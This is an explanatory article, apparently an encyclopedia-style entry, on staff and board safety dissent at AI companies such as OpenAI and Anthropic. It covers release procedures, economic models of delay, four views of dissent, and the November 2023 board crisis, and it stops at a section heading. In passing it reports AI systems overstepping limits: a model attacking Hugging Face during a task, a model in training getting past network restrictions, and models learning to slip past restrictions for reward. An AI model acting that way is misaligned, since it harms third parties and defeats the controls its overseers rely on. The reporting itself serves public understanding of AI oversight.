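# Safety dissent inside AI companies and whether it slows them down

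## How insiders can object, and what counts as slowing a company

Safety dissent is objection by a company's own staff or directors to a decision they say is unacceptably dangerous. In the AI industry, it mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable built so far. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them. The best-known episodes run from OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023 to the resignations, staff letters and halted training runs of 2026. The dismissal's connection with safety is disputed.

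Most of the objectors wanted their companies to go more slowly, or at least more carefully. It is hard to tell whether the companies did, because a company can take an objection seriously, spend money on it, and still release its next model on schedule.

### From training to release

Most of the well-documented disputes took place at OpenAI, so its procedures are the most useful to know. Other companies have their own policies, which differ in the details. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (using the trained model inside the company) and external deployment (releasing it to customers).

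Developing a model begins with a decision to spend computing power. Engineers first train the model to predict text from a very large collection. They then put it through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. During this second stage a current model may write and run code, so it can do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argued that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI presented this as an aspiration and conceded that rigour would be difficult.

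Individual research jobs are now easy to halt at this stage. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that cuts off a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent, taking actions as well as answering questions, must also have an approved safety case, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*. But halting a job doesn't stop the training programme. A researcher who halts a faulty run may see a repaired version start three hours later, and executives decide whether to suspend the whole programme.

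Testing has a more formal procedure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff measure a model's abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They compare the results with two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model at "Critical" could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would suffice.

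The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards, but it has no veto. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms, accepts or rejects its advice, and makes the final decision to release. OpenAI also states that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership may decide without it.

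Companies usually use a finished model internally before releasing it to the public. Employees can then connect it to the wider internet and to the company's internal messages, code and infrastructure, which raises the risk, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). The 2025 framework covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they represent a substantial advance in capability. Still, a dissenter who gets a public release delayed may not change how the company uses the model internally.

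The board of directors oversees OpenAI's chief executive. In 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee, which management briefs on the safety evaluations for major releases. Under the Preparedness Framework, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. It can also dismiss the chief executive, as it did in November 2023. The chief executive and the board are therefore the two parties inside OpenAI that can formally stop a release. This may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

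Investors have no role in this procedure, but their money gives them influence. They can decline to pay for the next round of computing power or press directors to change their minds. An investor who expects a return from the next model has little reason to want it delayed.

Regulators have legal force but often act only after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has promised the four firms, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its models and staff. These outside evaluators will examine the company's safeguards and report on them, but ITPro does not mention any power to stop a training run.

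### Why staff might fear loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, contain or stop an AI system. This could happen without the system bearing anyone ill will. Engineers train a frontier model by rewarding results rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it can learn to get results in ways nobody wanted, for instance by slipping past a restriction that kept it from a good score. This is a nuisance in a weak model, but a model that can work for hours without supervision and break into computers could use the same habit to defeat the barriers around it. Staff have already seen smaller versions of this. In July 2026 an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.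 OpenAI also expects that if AI systems take over the work of building their successors, new risks could emerge faster than its present oversight could catch them. The most extreme outcome is human extinction, which Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) described as possible in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. How likely any of this is remains contested, even among colleagues at the same company.

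### Ways to object

Insiders usually object by arguing inside the company, which leaves the decision with the people who were already going to make it. At OpenAI, any employee may report a suspected breach of the *Preparedness Framework*, and may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This access matters because an employee who hasn't seen the tests has little evidence to support an objection.

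An appeal to the board bypasses the chief executive. After the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. This route is weakened by directors' dependence on management for much of what they know. A board that hears about a model mainly from the people who want to release it may have trouble weighing a complaint from someone three levels down.

Employees who resign in protest deprive the company of their labour and, if they explain why publicly, also make an accusation against it. They may lose money and the freedom to speak if the company asks departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids them to criticise it.

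A public letter lets many people object together, and some of them can stay in their jobs. It also takes the dispute to outsiders who may be able to act on it, such as legislators and customers.

Disclosure to an authority means taking evidence to a regulator or another public body. An employee who does this may have whistleblower protection, meaning law or company policy that forbids punishing people who report danger or wrongdoing. Hilton and colleagues pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal conduct, while much of what they feared was legal. They asked companies for an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body, and accepted that, once this existed, staff should try it before going public.

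The standard vocabulary for insider dissent comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) how people respond when a firm, organisation or state that they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Resignation is exit, while internal argument, appeals to the board, letters and disclosures are voice. A resignation with a public explanation is both. Loyalty, his third term, is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment and so gives voice time to have an effect.

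Hirschman argued that the option of exit can either strengthen or weaken voice. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and they are the ones who would have complained the most had they stayed. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway. When customers with urgent business switched to lorries, the railway lost its most demanding critics, and its managers carried on as before.

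Hirschman's argument applies directly to AI companies. A researcher alarmed by a coming release could often get a job at a rival within the week. If the alarmed researchers leave, fewer people remain to raise the next objection, and they have less standing. But exit can hurt an AI company in a way that it did not hurt the railway in Hirschman's example. Losing ten researchers may do far more damage to a company short of expert staff than losing ten customers does to a subsidised railway.

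Insiders who stay and object can still have little influence. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to expect the doubts, listened politely, and discounted them. A safety team can end up in the same position, where its loyalty eases consciences at the company more than it changes decisions.

Later scholars have questioned how exit and voice interact. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reappraisal that followed the book's fiftieth anniversary in 2020, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, but respond less when leaving is possible but hard. If that is right, employees of AI companies may be badly placed. Their skills make it easy to find other work, but they are bound by contracts and would forfeit shares if they left. This is an extrapolation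 from a general theory, not a finding about AI laboratories.

### What counts as slowing a company

Dissent can have five sorts of effect, and people who argue about whether it "worked" often have different ones in mind.

- Cancellation: the company abandons a training run or a release for good.
- Delay: the company goes ahead, but later.
- Conditions on release: the company goes ahead with restrictions, such as a shorter list of customers or closer monitoring of use.
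- More resources for safety: the company assigns more staff, money or computing power to safety work.
- Changed rules: the company alters its procedures, for example by creating a hotline or requiring a safety case before training continues.

Only cancellation and delay slow a company directly. The rest may slow it indirectly, but they can also speed it up. A rule that demands more evidence before each training run may add time to every later model. OpenAI has said it expects its own safety cases to slow its releases, according to IT之家. Conditions can bring a release forward if management would otherwise have waited until the model was fit for everyone, and more safety researchers may clear obstacles sooner. A company can also relax its rules. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI says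 so publicly, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival.

Delay needs a stricter definition, because AI companies miss dates for all sorts of reasons. Counterfactual delay is the time by which a release came later than it would have come without the dissent:

counterfactual delay = actual release date − release date had nobody objected

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March. Staff object that the safety tests are inadequate, management agrees to run more, and the model comes out on 30 April, 60 days late. Engineers had also found a technical fault, unrelated to the objection, that took until 15 April to repair. The repair alone would have delayed the release by 45 days, so the objection added 15, although the objectors might attribute all 60 to it.

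The counterfactual delay depends heavily on the details of the example. If the extra tests had finished on 31 March, while the repair was still under way, the release would have come on 15 April with or without the objection. The counterfactual delay would then be zero, even though management had given the objectors everything they asked for. If instead the extra tests had exposed the fault, and the company would otherwise have released the faulty model on 1 March, dissent would account for all 60 days.

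The second date in the formula is hard to estimate because nobody ever observes it. An announced launch date is a poor substitute, since companies announce dates they cannot keep. Internal schedules and sworn testimony are better, where they exist. Accidents make the estimate harder still. A company may stop work after an accident whether or not its staff complain, so a complaint made the same week will seem to have had more effect than it did.

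A delay to one release does not necessarily reduce deployment pace, meaning how quickly a company moves from one model to the next, counting training, testing and release. If training of the successor continues while the current model waits, the successor may arrive on time. Training can also be halted. In August 2026 Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with affected work until their training runs met new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). This slowed the affected research, but it would have delayed a release only if the release was waiting for that work.

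### The main cases

The dates of the 2026 pauses follow Infosecurity Magazine, The Free Press Journal and IT之家.

- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- May 2024: The leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, formed in July 2023 to work out how to control AI more capable than people, resign, and OpenAI dissolves the team.
- 4 June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the "right to warn" letter.
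- During 2026: Further staff letters, resignations and firings at AI companies.
- 7 August 2026: OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra, a model it has not yet released.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in deployment-focused training and keeps its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold.
- 20 September 2026: A model in training gets past OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company halts training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

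## Four views of what safety dissent can achieve

People disagree about what the objectors achieved, even when they agree about the dates of these episodes. Some think competition makes dissent nearly useless. Others blame weak legal protection, powerless directors and secrecy, which reformers could fix. Company leaders tend to say they listened and sometimes found the objectors wrong. A more hopeful group thinks dissent works slowly, by making staff harder to recruit and by preparing proposals that companies and governments take up after an accident. Few people hold only one of these views, and one Anthropic employee makes good arguments for two of them.

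### Competition and money defeat dissent

The pessimistic view rests on four premises:

1. Delay is expensive, because the company loses sales while its costs continue.
2. Rivals will release comparable models anyway, so a company that waits loses customers and does little for public safety.
3. The company can replace the people who object.
4. The people who leave are the ones most willing to object, so those who remain are more compliant.

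If all four are true, management will overrule any objection that threatens the schedule, and will lose little by doing so. The reasoning comes down to an inequality. A company waits only if

expected harm averted > lost revenue + lost ground to rivals

The expected harm averted is the reduction in the chance of a disaster multiplied by the cost the company assigns to it. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its financial reason to wait is a tenth as strong as it would be if it expected to pay for all of it.

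Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company could hold back a finished model for two months of extra testing. The delay would cost it $2.5 billion, made up of $0.8 billion in lost sales ($400 million a month) and $1.7 billion from customers lost to rivals. Safety staff think the tests would cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster for the company from 3% to 1%. That would reduce the expected loss by 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the company releases the model.

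| Situation | Harm averted by waiting | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | Release |
| Staff show that the present risk is 7%, not 3% | $3 billion | $2.5 billion | Wait |
| Key staff will resign over a release, at a cost of $2 billion | $3 billion | $2.5 billion | Wait |
| The same staff will resign, but replacing them costs $0.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.5 billion | Release |
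| Rivals agree to wait too | $1 billion | $0.8 billion | Wait |

Staff can do little about the lost revenue. They can change management's estimate of the danger if they have convincing evidence. They can also make a release more expensive by threatening to resign, if they would be costly to replace. Once they resign, the company has paid the $2 billion and, as Hirschman warned, has fewer critics left.

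A company will wait if its rivals agree to wait too, even if nobody there has changed their mind about the danger. Staff at a single company can't arrange such an agreement, so some have asked governments to do it. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories accepted that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

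Competition also gives leaders who care about the public less reason to wait. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, holding back your own averts less of the harm. Anthropic gave this as its reason in February 2026 for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules by which it manages catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that since September 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic conceded that this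 hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. It will delay if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic can't yet match them. In both situations Anthropic would lose relatively little ground by waiting, because its rivals are either far behind or already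 taking on the burden of being careful. If one reckless competitor keeps up, neither promise applies. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, but that leaves the choice with management.

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that under the old promise, the next tier of safeguards would have required Anthropic to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that level of security by then without a pause that might last years or restrictions with a similar effect. He didn't think Anthropic should slow down like that on its own.

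This is the best single piece of evidence for the pessimists. Anthropic wrote the rule itself, so nobody had to persuade it of the principle, and it still withdrew the rule before it could force a long delay. The change also directly weakens dissenters' arguments, because a researcher makes a stronger case when she can point to a company promise than when she can only say she is worried.

Still, the promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a rival was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they also note that it kept all its existing protections. Under the old rule, the company also had a reason to fool itself about whether a model had crossed a threshold, since declaring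 that it had could trigger a pause. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out had become harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a detailed argument about the model's risks, so even a fairly mild consequence depended on a doubtful call. Karnofsky gave design flaws of this kind as his main motive. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking even a badly designed promise damages trust.

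The pessimists are most open to challenge when they treat rivals' behaviour as fixed. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and might have prompted the collective action Anthropic says it wants. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while going ahead anyway wouldn't provoke the same reaction. If a pause led governments to restrain every company, the one that paused would lose much less ground than it feared.

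Karnofsky replies that there is a wide "grey zone" between being unable to show that risk is low and being able to convince the world that it is high. He expects AI companies to spend a long time in that zone. A company that paused there would probably seem to be crying wolf, and people would take its next warning less seriously. He is also more pessimistic than the petitioners about a deal, since he doesn't regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. One reason to agree with him would be that some developers want to race even if everyone else stops, which would leave staff with no bargain to demand.

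Karnofsky's argument against pausing alone depends on the evidence, though, which can change, and he allows that a unilateral pause might one day be the best way to sound the alarm. In the summer of 2026, Axios reported, Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, although no international framework existed to make rivals do the same. Competition makes a company tolerate more danger before it stops. The pessimists' view also requires that staff can hardly ever show in advance that the danger is great enough to make the company stop.

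### Dissent lacked authority, protection and evidence

Reformers accept most of what the pessimists say about money. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that special corporate structures wouldn't change this. It concludes that warnings fail because the people who give them lack things that companies and legislators could supply.

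Their argument starts from the private information AI companies have about what their systems can do, how well their protections work and how large the various risks are. The companies have only weak obligations to share any of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. Until governments can oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements let those employees take their concerns only to the company that may be causing the problem, and some have good reason to fear retaliation. If companies or legislators removed these obstacles, warnings would reach people with the power to act on them.

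The list of signatures fits this account. Four of the thirteen signatories worked at OpenAI at the time, and all four signed anonymously. The only current employee of any company who signed by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. This is what one would expect if OpenAI staff feared punishment, though the numbers are small and people stay anonymous for many reasons.

Protecting employees who raise safety concerns doesn't help much if the people they warn can't act. As OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley formally held the strongest power anyone inside the company has, but when they and other directors dismissed Altman, he returned. In May 2024 they wrote in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and called on governments to regulate. Legislators have put more effort into protecting staff who speak up than into making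 sure someone can act on their warnings. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI whistleblower bill in 2025, and the state senator Scott Wiener wrote whistleblower protections into California's law on frontier AI.

Evidence may be the hardest of the three to supply, because some of the most relevant facts are also the most valuable trade secrets. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 had warned internally that new model designs, which companies guard closely, might be more capable but harder to understand or control. That autumn, Anthropic agreed to give staff of the evaluator METR "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools, except for model architectures, which it said had a high risk of leaking. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. These details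 come from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Outside evaluators with such limits can check a great deal but may still be unable to examine the designs that worried the researchers.

Anthropic's 2026 policy offers a partial test of the reformers' view, because it dropped the promise to pause while giving staff much of what the reformers want. Employees may report breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, tell the board about reports every quarter, and protect those who make them from retaliation. It also promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Staff with regular clearance can read its unredacted risk reports, so they can object if the public version leaves out too much. A March 2026 update also lets employees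 ask informally whether something might be a violation.

These protections make it safer to report that a company has broken its policy, but they do not help much when the company has changed the policy. The reporting process covers breaches, and since February 2026, training a more dangerous model without the safeguards the old policy required may not be a breach if a competitor is close behind.

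Reformers can answer that this is why they want people outside the company to have authority. Anthropic more or less agrees, saying the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. An employee's report to such a body would reach someone who could refuse permission.

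Karnofsky's grey zone is a more serious difficulty, because decisive evidence may not exist, even in secret. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. If Anthropic can't settle the question with full access to its own models, a whistleblower who takes documents to a regulator won't either.

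A legislature could solve this by putting the burden of proof on the company. Staff would then only need to show a flaw in its case for safety, which is much easier and which insiders are well placed to do. But Karnofsky thinks he and others overestimated how willing politicians were to treat AI as dangerous until someone proves it safe. The reformers are right that people can supply authority, protection and evidence, but whether anyone will supply the authority depends on politics outside the companies, where staff have less influence.

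### There was little to correct

Company leaders don't usually deny that AI is dangerous. They say they weigh objections and sometimes decide the objector is mistaken. On this view, an objection may cause no delay because it was considered fairly and rejected, and the lack of delay would then be the correct result.

OpenAI took this line over the October firings. It gave a "breach of trust" as its reason, ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told the Wall Street Journal that the researchers had violated policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them "for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. Yet OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with them on a central point, that protecting monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. Monitorability is how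 far people can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading the reasoning it writes out before acting. Altman went further, according to Axios. He told reporters that slowing the pace as models grow more capable was "in everyone's interest", and said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which, if true, means that management helped with some of the best-known dissent of 2026.

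Some people who work on AI risk also think the more alarming accounts of it go too far. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he didn't think catastrophic risk from present systems was high. In *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025), a compilation from the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argues that misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its makers didn't intend) probably won't kill everyone, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra discusses the stories about misalignment that she doesn't believe. In June 2026 the same podcast interviewed Rohin Shah about running safety work at Google DeepMind and where he disagrees with "doomers" (the term in the Play Podcasts listing).

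None of these three dismisses the subject. Karnofsky's part of the compilation also covered the dangers of AI that does what its makers want. The three support a narrower claim that is still useful to company leaders, which is that someone can take loss of control seriously, know the technical work well, and think a particular colleague's alarm is excessive.

Karnofsky adds that giving in to excessive demands can make a company less safe. He wants the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of "business pain". When a safety rule seems unreasonable to the engineers who must carry it out, they may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. Safety staff may also end up doing the compliance work, and resentment of one bad rule can spread to safety work in general. He worries, for instance, that Anthropic's focus on guarding model weights led it to neglect many smaller, duller security improvements.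 A manager could be right to reject a burdensome safety proposal on safety grounds alone.

The people best placed to judge kept leaving, which is hard to explain if so little needed correcting. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, made this argument a few days after the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team resigned. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for someone who feared advanced AI and wanted to make it safe. It had the leading models to study, talented colleagues and a great deal of money, and its employees would be among the first to know if something went badly wrong. Salib reasoned that people who gave all this up must have concluded that the company had abandoned its commitment to making AI safe.

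Salib considered some less worrying explanations. He found it implausible that OpenAI was closing an obsolete department because it had solved the problem or discovered that its systems would never be dangerous enough to matter. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, were skilled enough to move to well-paid work on making models more capable. He also considered that colleagues might have come to disagree honestly about the danger, but argued that a company that had treated its work as an existential threat to humanity ten months earlier should not disband the team responsible for addressing that threat while its own chief scientist was still worried.

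His point about honest disagreement is good, because leaders can give an objection a fair hearing and still take an unreasonable risk by rejecting it. But he moves too quickly from the resignations to the claim that OpenAI had given up on safety. A researcher may leave because a rival offers more computing power for the same work, or because relations with the chief executive have broken down. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month, so he did not think OpenAI was the best place to do the work he cared about. His departure shows he had lost confidence in OpenAI, which is evidence against the company's leaders but is not proof.

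Outsiders can do little to check a claim that management weighed an objection, because the weighing happens in private. By November 2026, many insiders doubted such claims. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reports that more than two dozen people familiar with the matter told Axios that researchers and executives at companies including Anthropic and OpenAI were divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Some researchers wanted a pause in training, and several workers questioned how seriously management took safety. Company leaders describe the division as honest disagreement among well-informed colleagues, but widespread doubt about their good faith is harder for them to explain.

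The accidents of 2026 have also made it harder to say that little needed correcting. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". One can defend OpenAI's response, since it stopped, investigated and tightened its rules, but that does not justify its earlier judgement that its precautions were good enough. Outsiders can test the leaders' view. If management really weighs objections, staff should win some of the time, and more often when their evidence is better.

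### Dissent works late and indirectly

Safety dissent may have effects that don't show up in a company's next release. In late 2026 Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued for a much larger effort to hold AI companies to account. He wanted staff to object loudly and sometimes to resign and speak in public. He also wanted journalists to uncover what companies were hiding, experts to explain what was wrong with it, and advocates to make sure people noticed.

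Wiblin gives two reasons why this pressure works. Many people inside the companies sincerely want to do the right thing, so a good argument wins support there. Companies also fear that their own staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. The second reason contradicts the pessimists' premise that objectors are easy to replace. If Wiblin is right, an objection can hurt a company even when the objector stays in her job, because it can influence her colleagues and possible recruits.

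He also thinks public pressure is becoming more important because events are moving too fast for legislation, which can take years. Public outrage can reach a company within hours. Wiblin calls the results so far "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort."

One of Wiblin's examples shows what such pressure can and can't do. In the autumn of 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting privately. The bill would have let the federal government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single court in Washington. The government would have had to prove that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and any order would have expired after 45 days. The bill would also have stopped states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or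 report incidents. Wiblin thought it would leave Anthropic largely free to decide when its work had become too dangerous to continue, and he urged the company's employees to say so.

After critics attacked the draft online, Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, thought Amodei's response was better than the company's first attempts to explain itself, but still found the situation troubling. When Wiblin wrote, Anthropic had not offered to let states halt training or deployment, which was what he cared about most. Much of the pressure seems to have come from outsiders, so the episode is better evidence that public criticism can influence a company than that staff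 can.

Dissent might also have a delayed effect by circulating proposals before anyone powerful wants them. The economist Milton Friedman observed that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas that are lying around. A company that has just had a frightening accident needs to announce something quickly, and it may adopt a plan that its safety staff proposed unsuccessfully a year earlier.

Scaling policies show that something like this can happen. In 2023, Karnofsky worked with METR to develop the idea that a company should say in advance which safeguards each level of capability requires. One of his goals was to try out practices that legislators could later adopt. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and eleven other companies followed with similar frameworks. According to Williams and Freund, these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European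 Union. The policies also changed what companies did in the meantime. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to certain kinds of misuse without a policy very like its own. But he and METR worked by offering a plan that the companies would accept, not by protesting. A voluntary pause was never one of his core goals, and the idea spread widely partly because it required less of companies than many dissenters wanted.

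The claim that dissent works indirectly is hard to disprove, because if a company changes course two years after a resignation, someone can always credit the resignation. Accidents could also explain the change. Axios traced the growing support for a slowdown in 2026 to a series of alarming disclosures, including the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's announcement that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. On that account, these events produced much of the dissent as well as the companies' response to it. OpenAI's part in drafting the petition raises another problem. Management may welcome a protest calling for action from Washington, because the company doesn't have to do anything in the meantime.

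Wiblin's best answer would be that an accident doesn't determine what a company does next. The company might fix one fault and resume work the same week, or stop for a month and change its rules. If staff pressure matters, the measures a company adopts after an accident should resemble what its staff had already been asking for, and go further than the fault required. Investigators could check this if they had dated internal proposals to compare with the company's later announcements.

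### The facts that divide these views

Much of the disagreement depends on what happened in particular cases, such as why OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023. If the directors feared losing control of AI, his return is a strong example of money and staff loyalty defeating a safety objection, and reformers must explain why the board's formal authority wasn't enough. If, as the law firm WilmerHale found, the directors had stopped trusting him for reasons unrelated to safety or the pace of development, the episode is much weaker evidence about safety dissent.

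The 2024 departures from OpenAI are a test case for what happens when objectors leave. The pessimists expect OpenAI to have continued at the same pace or faster, with fewer people left to complain. If Wiblin is right, the departures should have hurt the company later, by making it harder to hire or by leading it to make concessions to the staff who remained. Both predictions are hard to check because so much besides staffing affected OpenAI's releases.

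The main question for reformers is whether protecting employees makes their warnings effective. To show that it does, they need cases in which someone with power acted on a protected warning and would not otherwise have acted. Evidence that protected employees speak more often isn't enough. If many protected, well-documented warnings changed nothing, that would favour the pessimists, or else the company leaders who say the warnings were mistaken.

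The training pauses of 2026 could have come from staff pressure, accidents or both. Dissent would have contributed little to a pause that management ordered within hours of a break-in and lifted as soon as engineers had repaired the fault. It would have contributed more to a longer pause with conditions that staff had demanded earlier.

All of these cases depend on how much bargaining power staff have. In the invented example, the company waited when losing the objectors would have cost it $2 billion, and went ahead when it could replace them for $0.2 billion. Outsiders don't know which figure is closer to the cost of losing a real safety team. Bargaining power probably also depends on how many people threaten to leave at once, since a company can hire another evaluator far more easily than replace several hundred engineers in the middle of a training run.

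## Whether the OpenAI board acted from fear of losing control in November 2023

The pessimists and the reformers both use the OpenAI board crisis as evidence, and both tend to assume, as the press often did, that the directors were objecting on safety grounds. Fortune (2025) still described the initial explanation for Altman's removal as concern about his leadership and his communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety". Sworn testimony since then supports only part of this account.

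In the autumn of 2023 OpenAI had six directors. Three worked there: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent of management: Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. The board governed a nonprofit that controlled the business selling ChatGPT. Its duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work) benefits everyone. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that she had thought this arrangement was "structured to resist pressure from investors".

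She was testifying in Musk v. Altman, the source of most of the sworn evidence. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, the following spring. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk said he would appeal. The case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict doesn't settle why the directors dismissed Altman.

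### The five days

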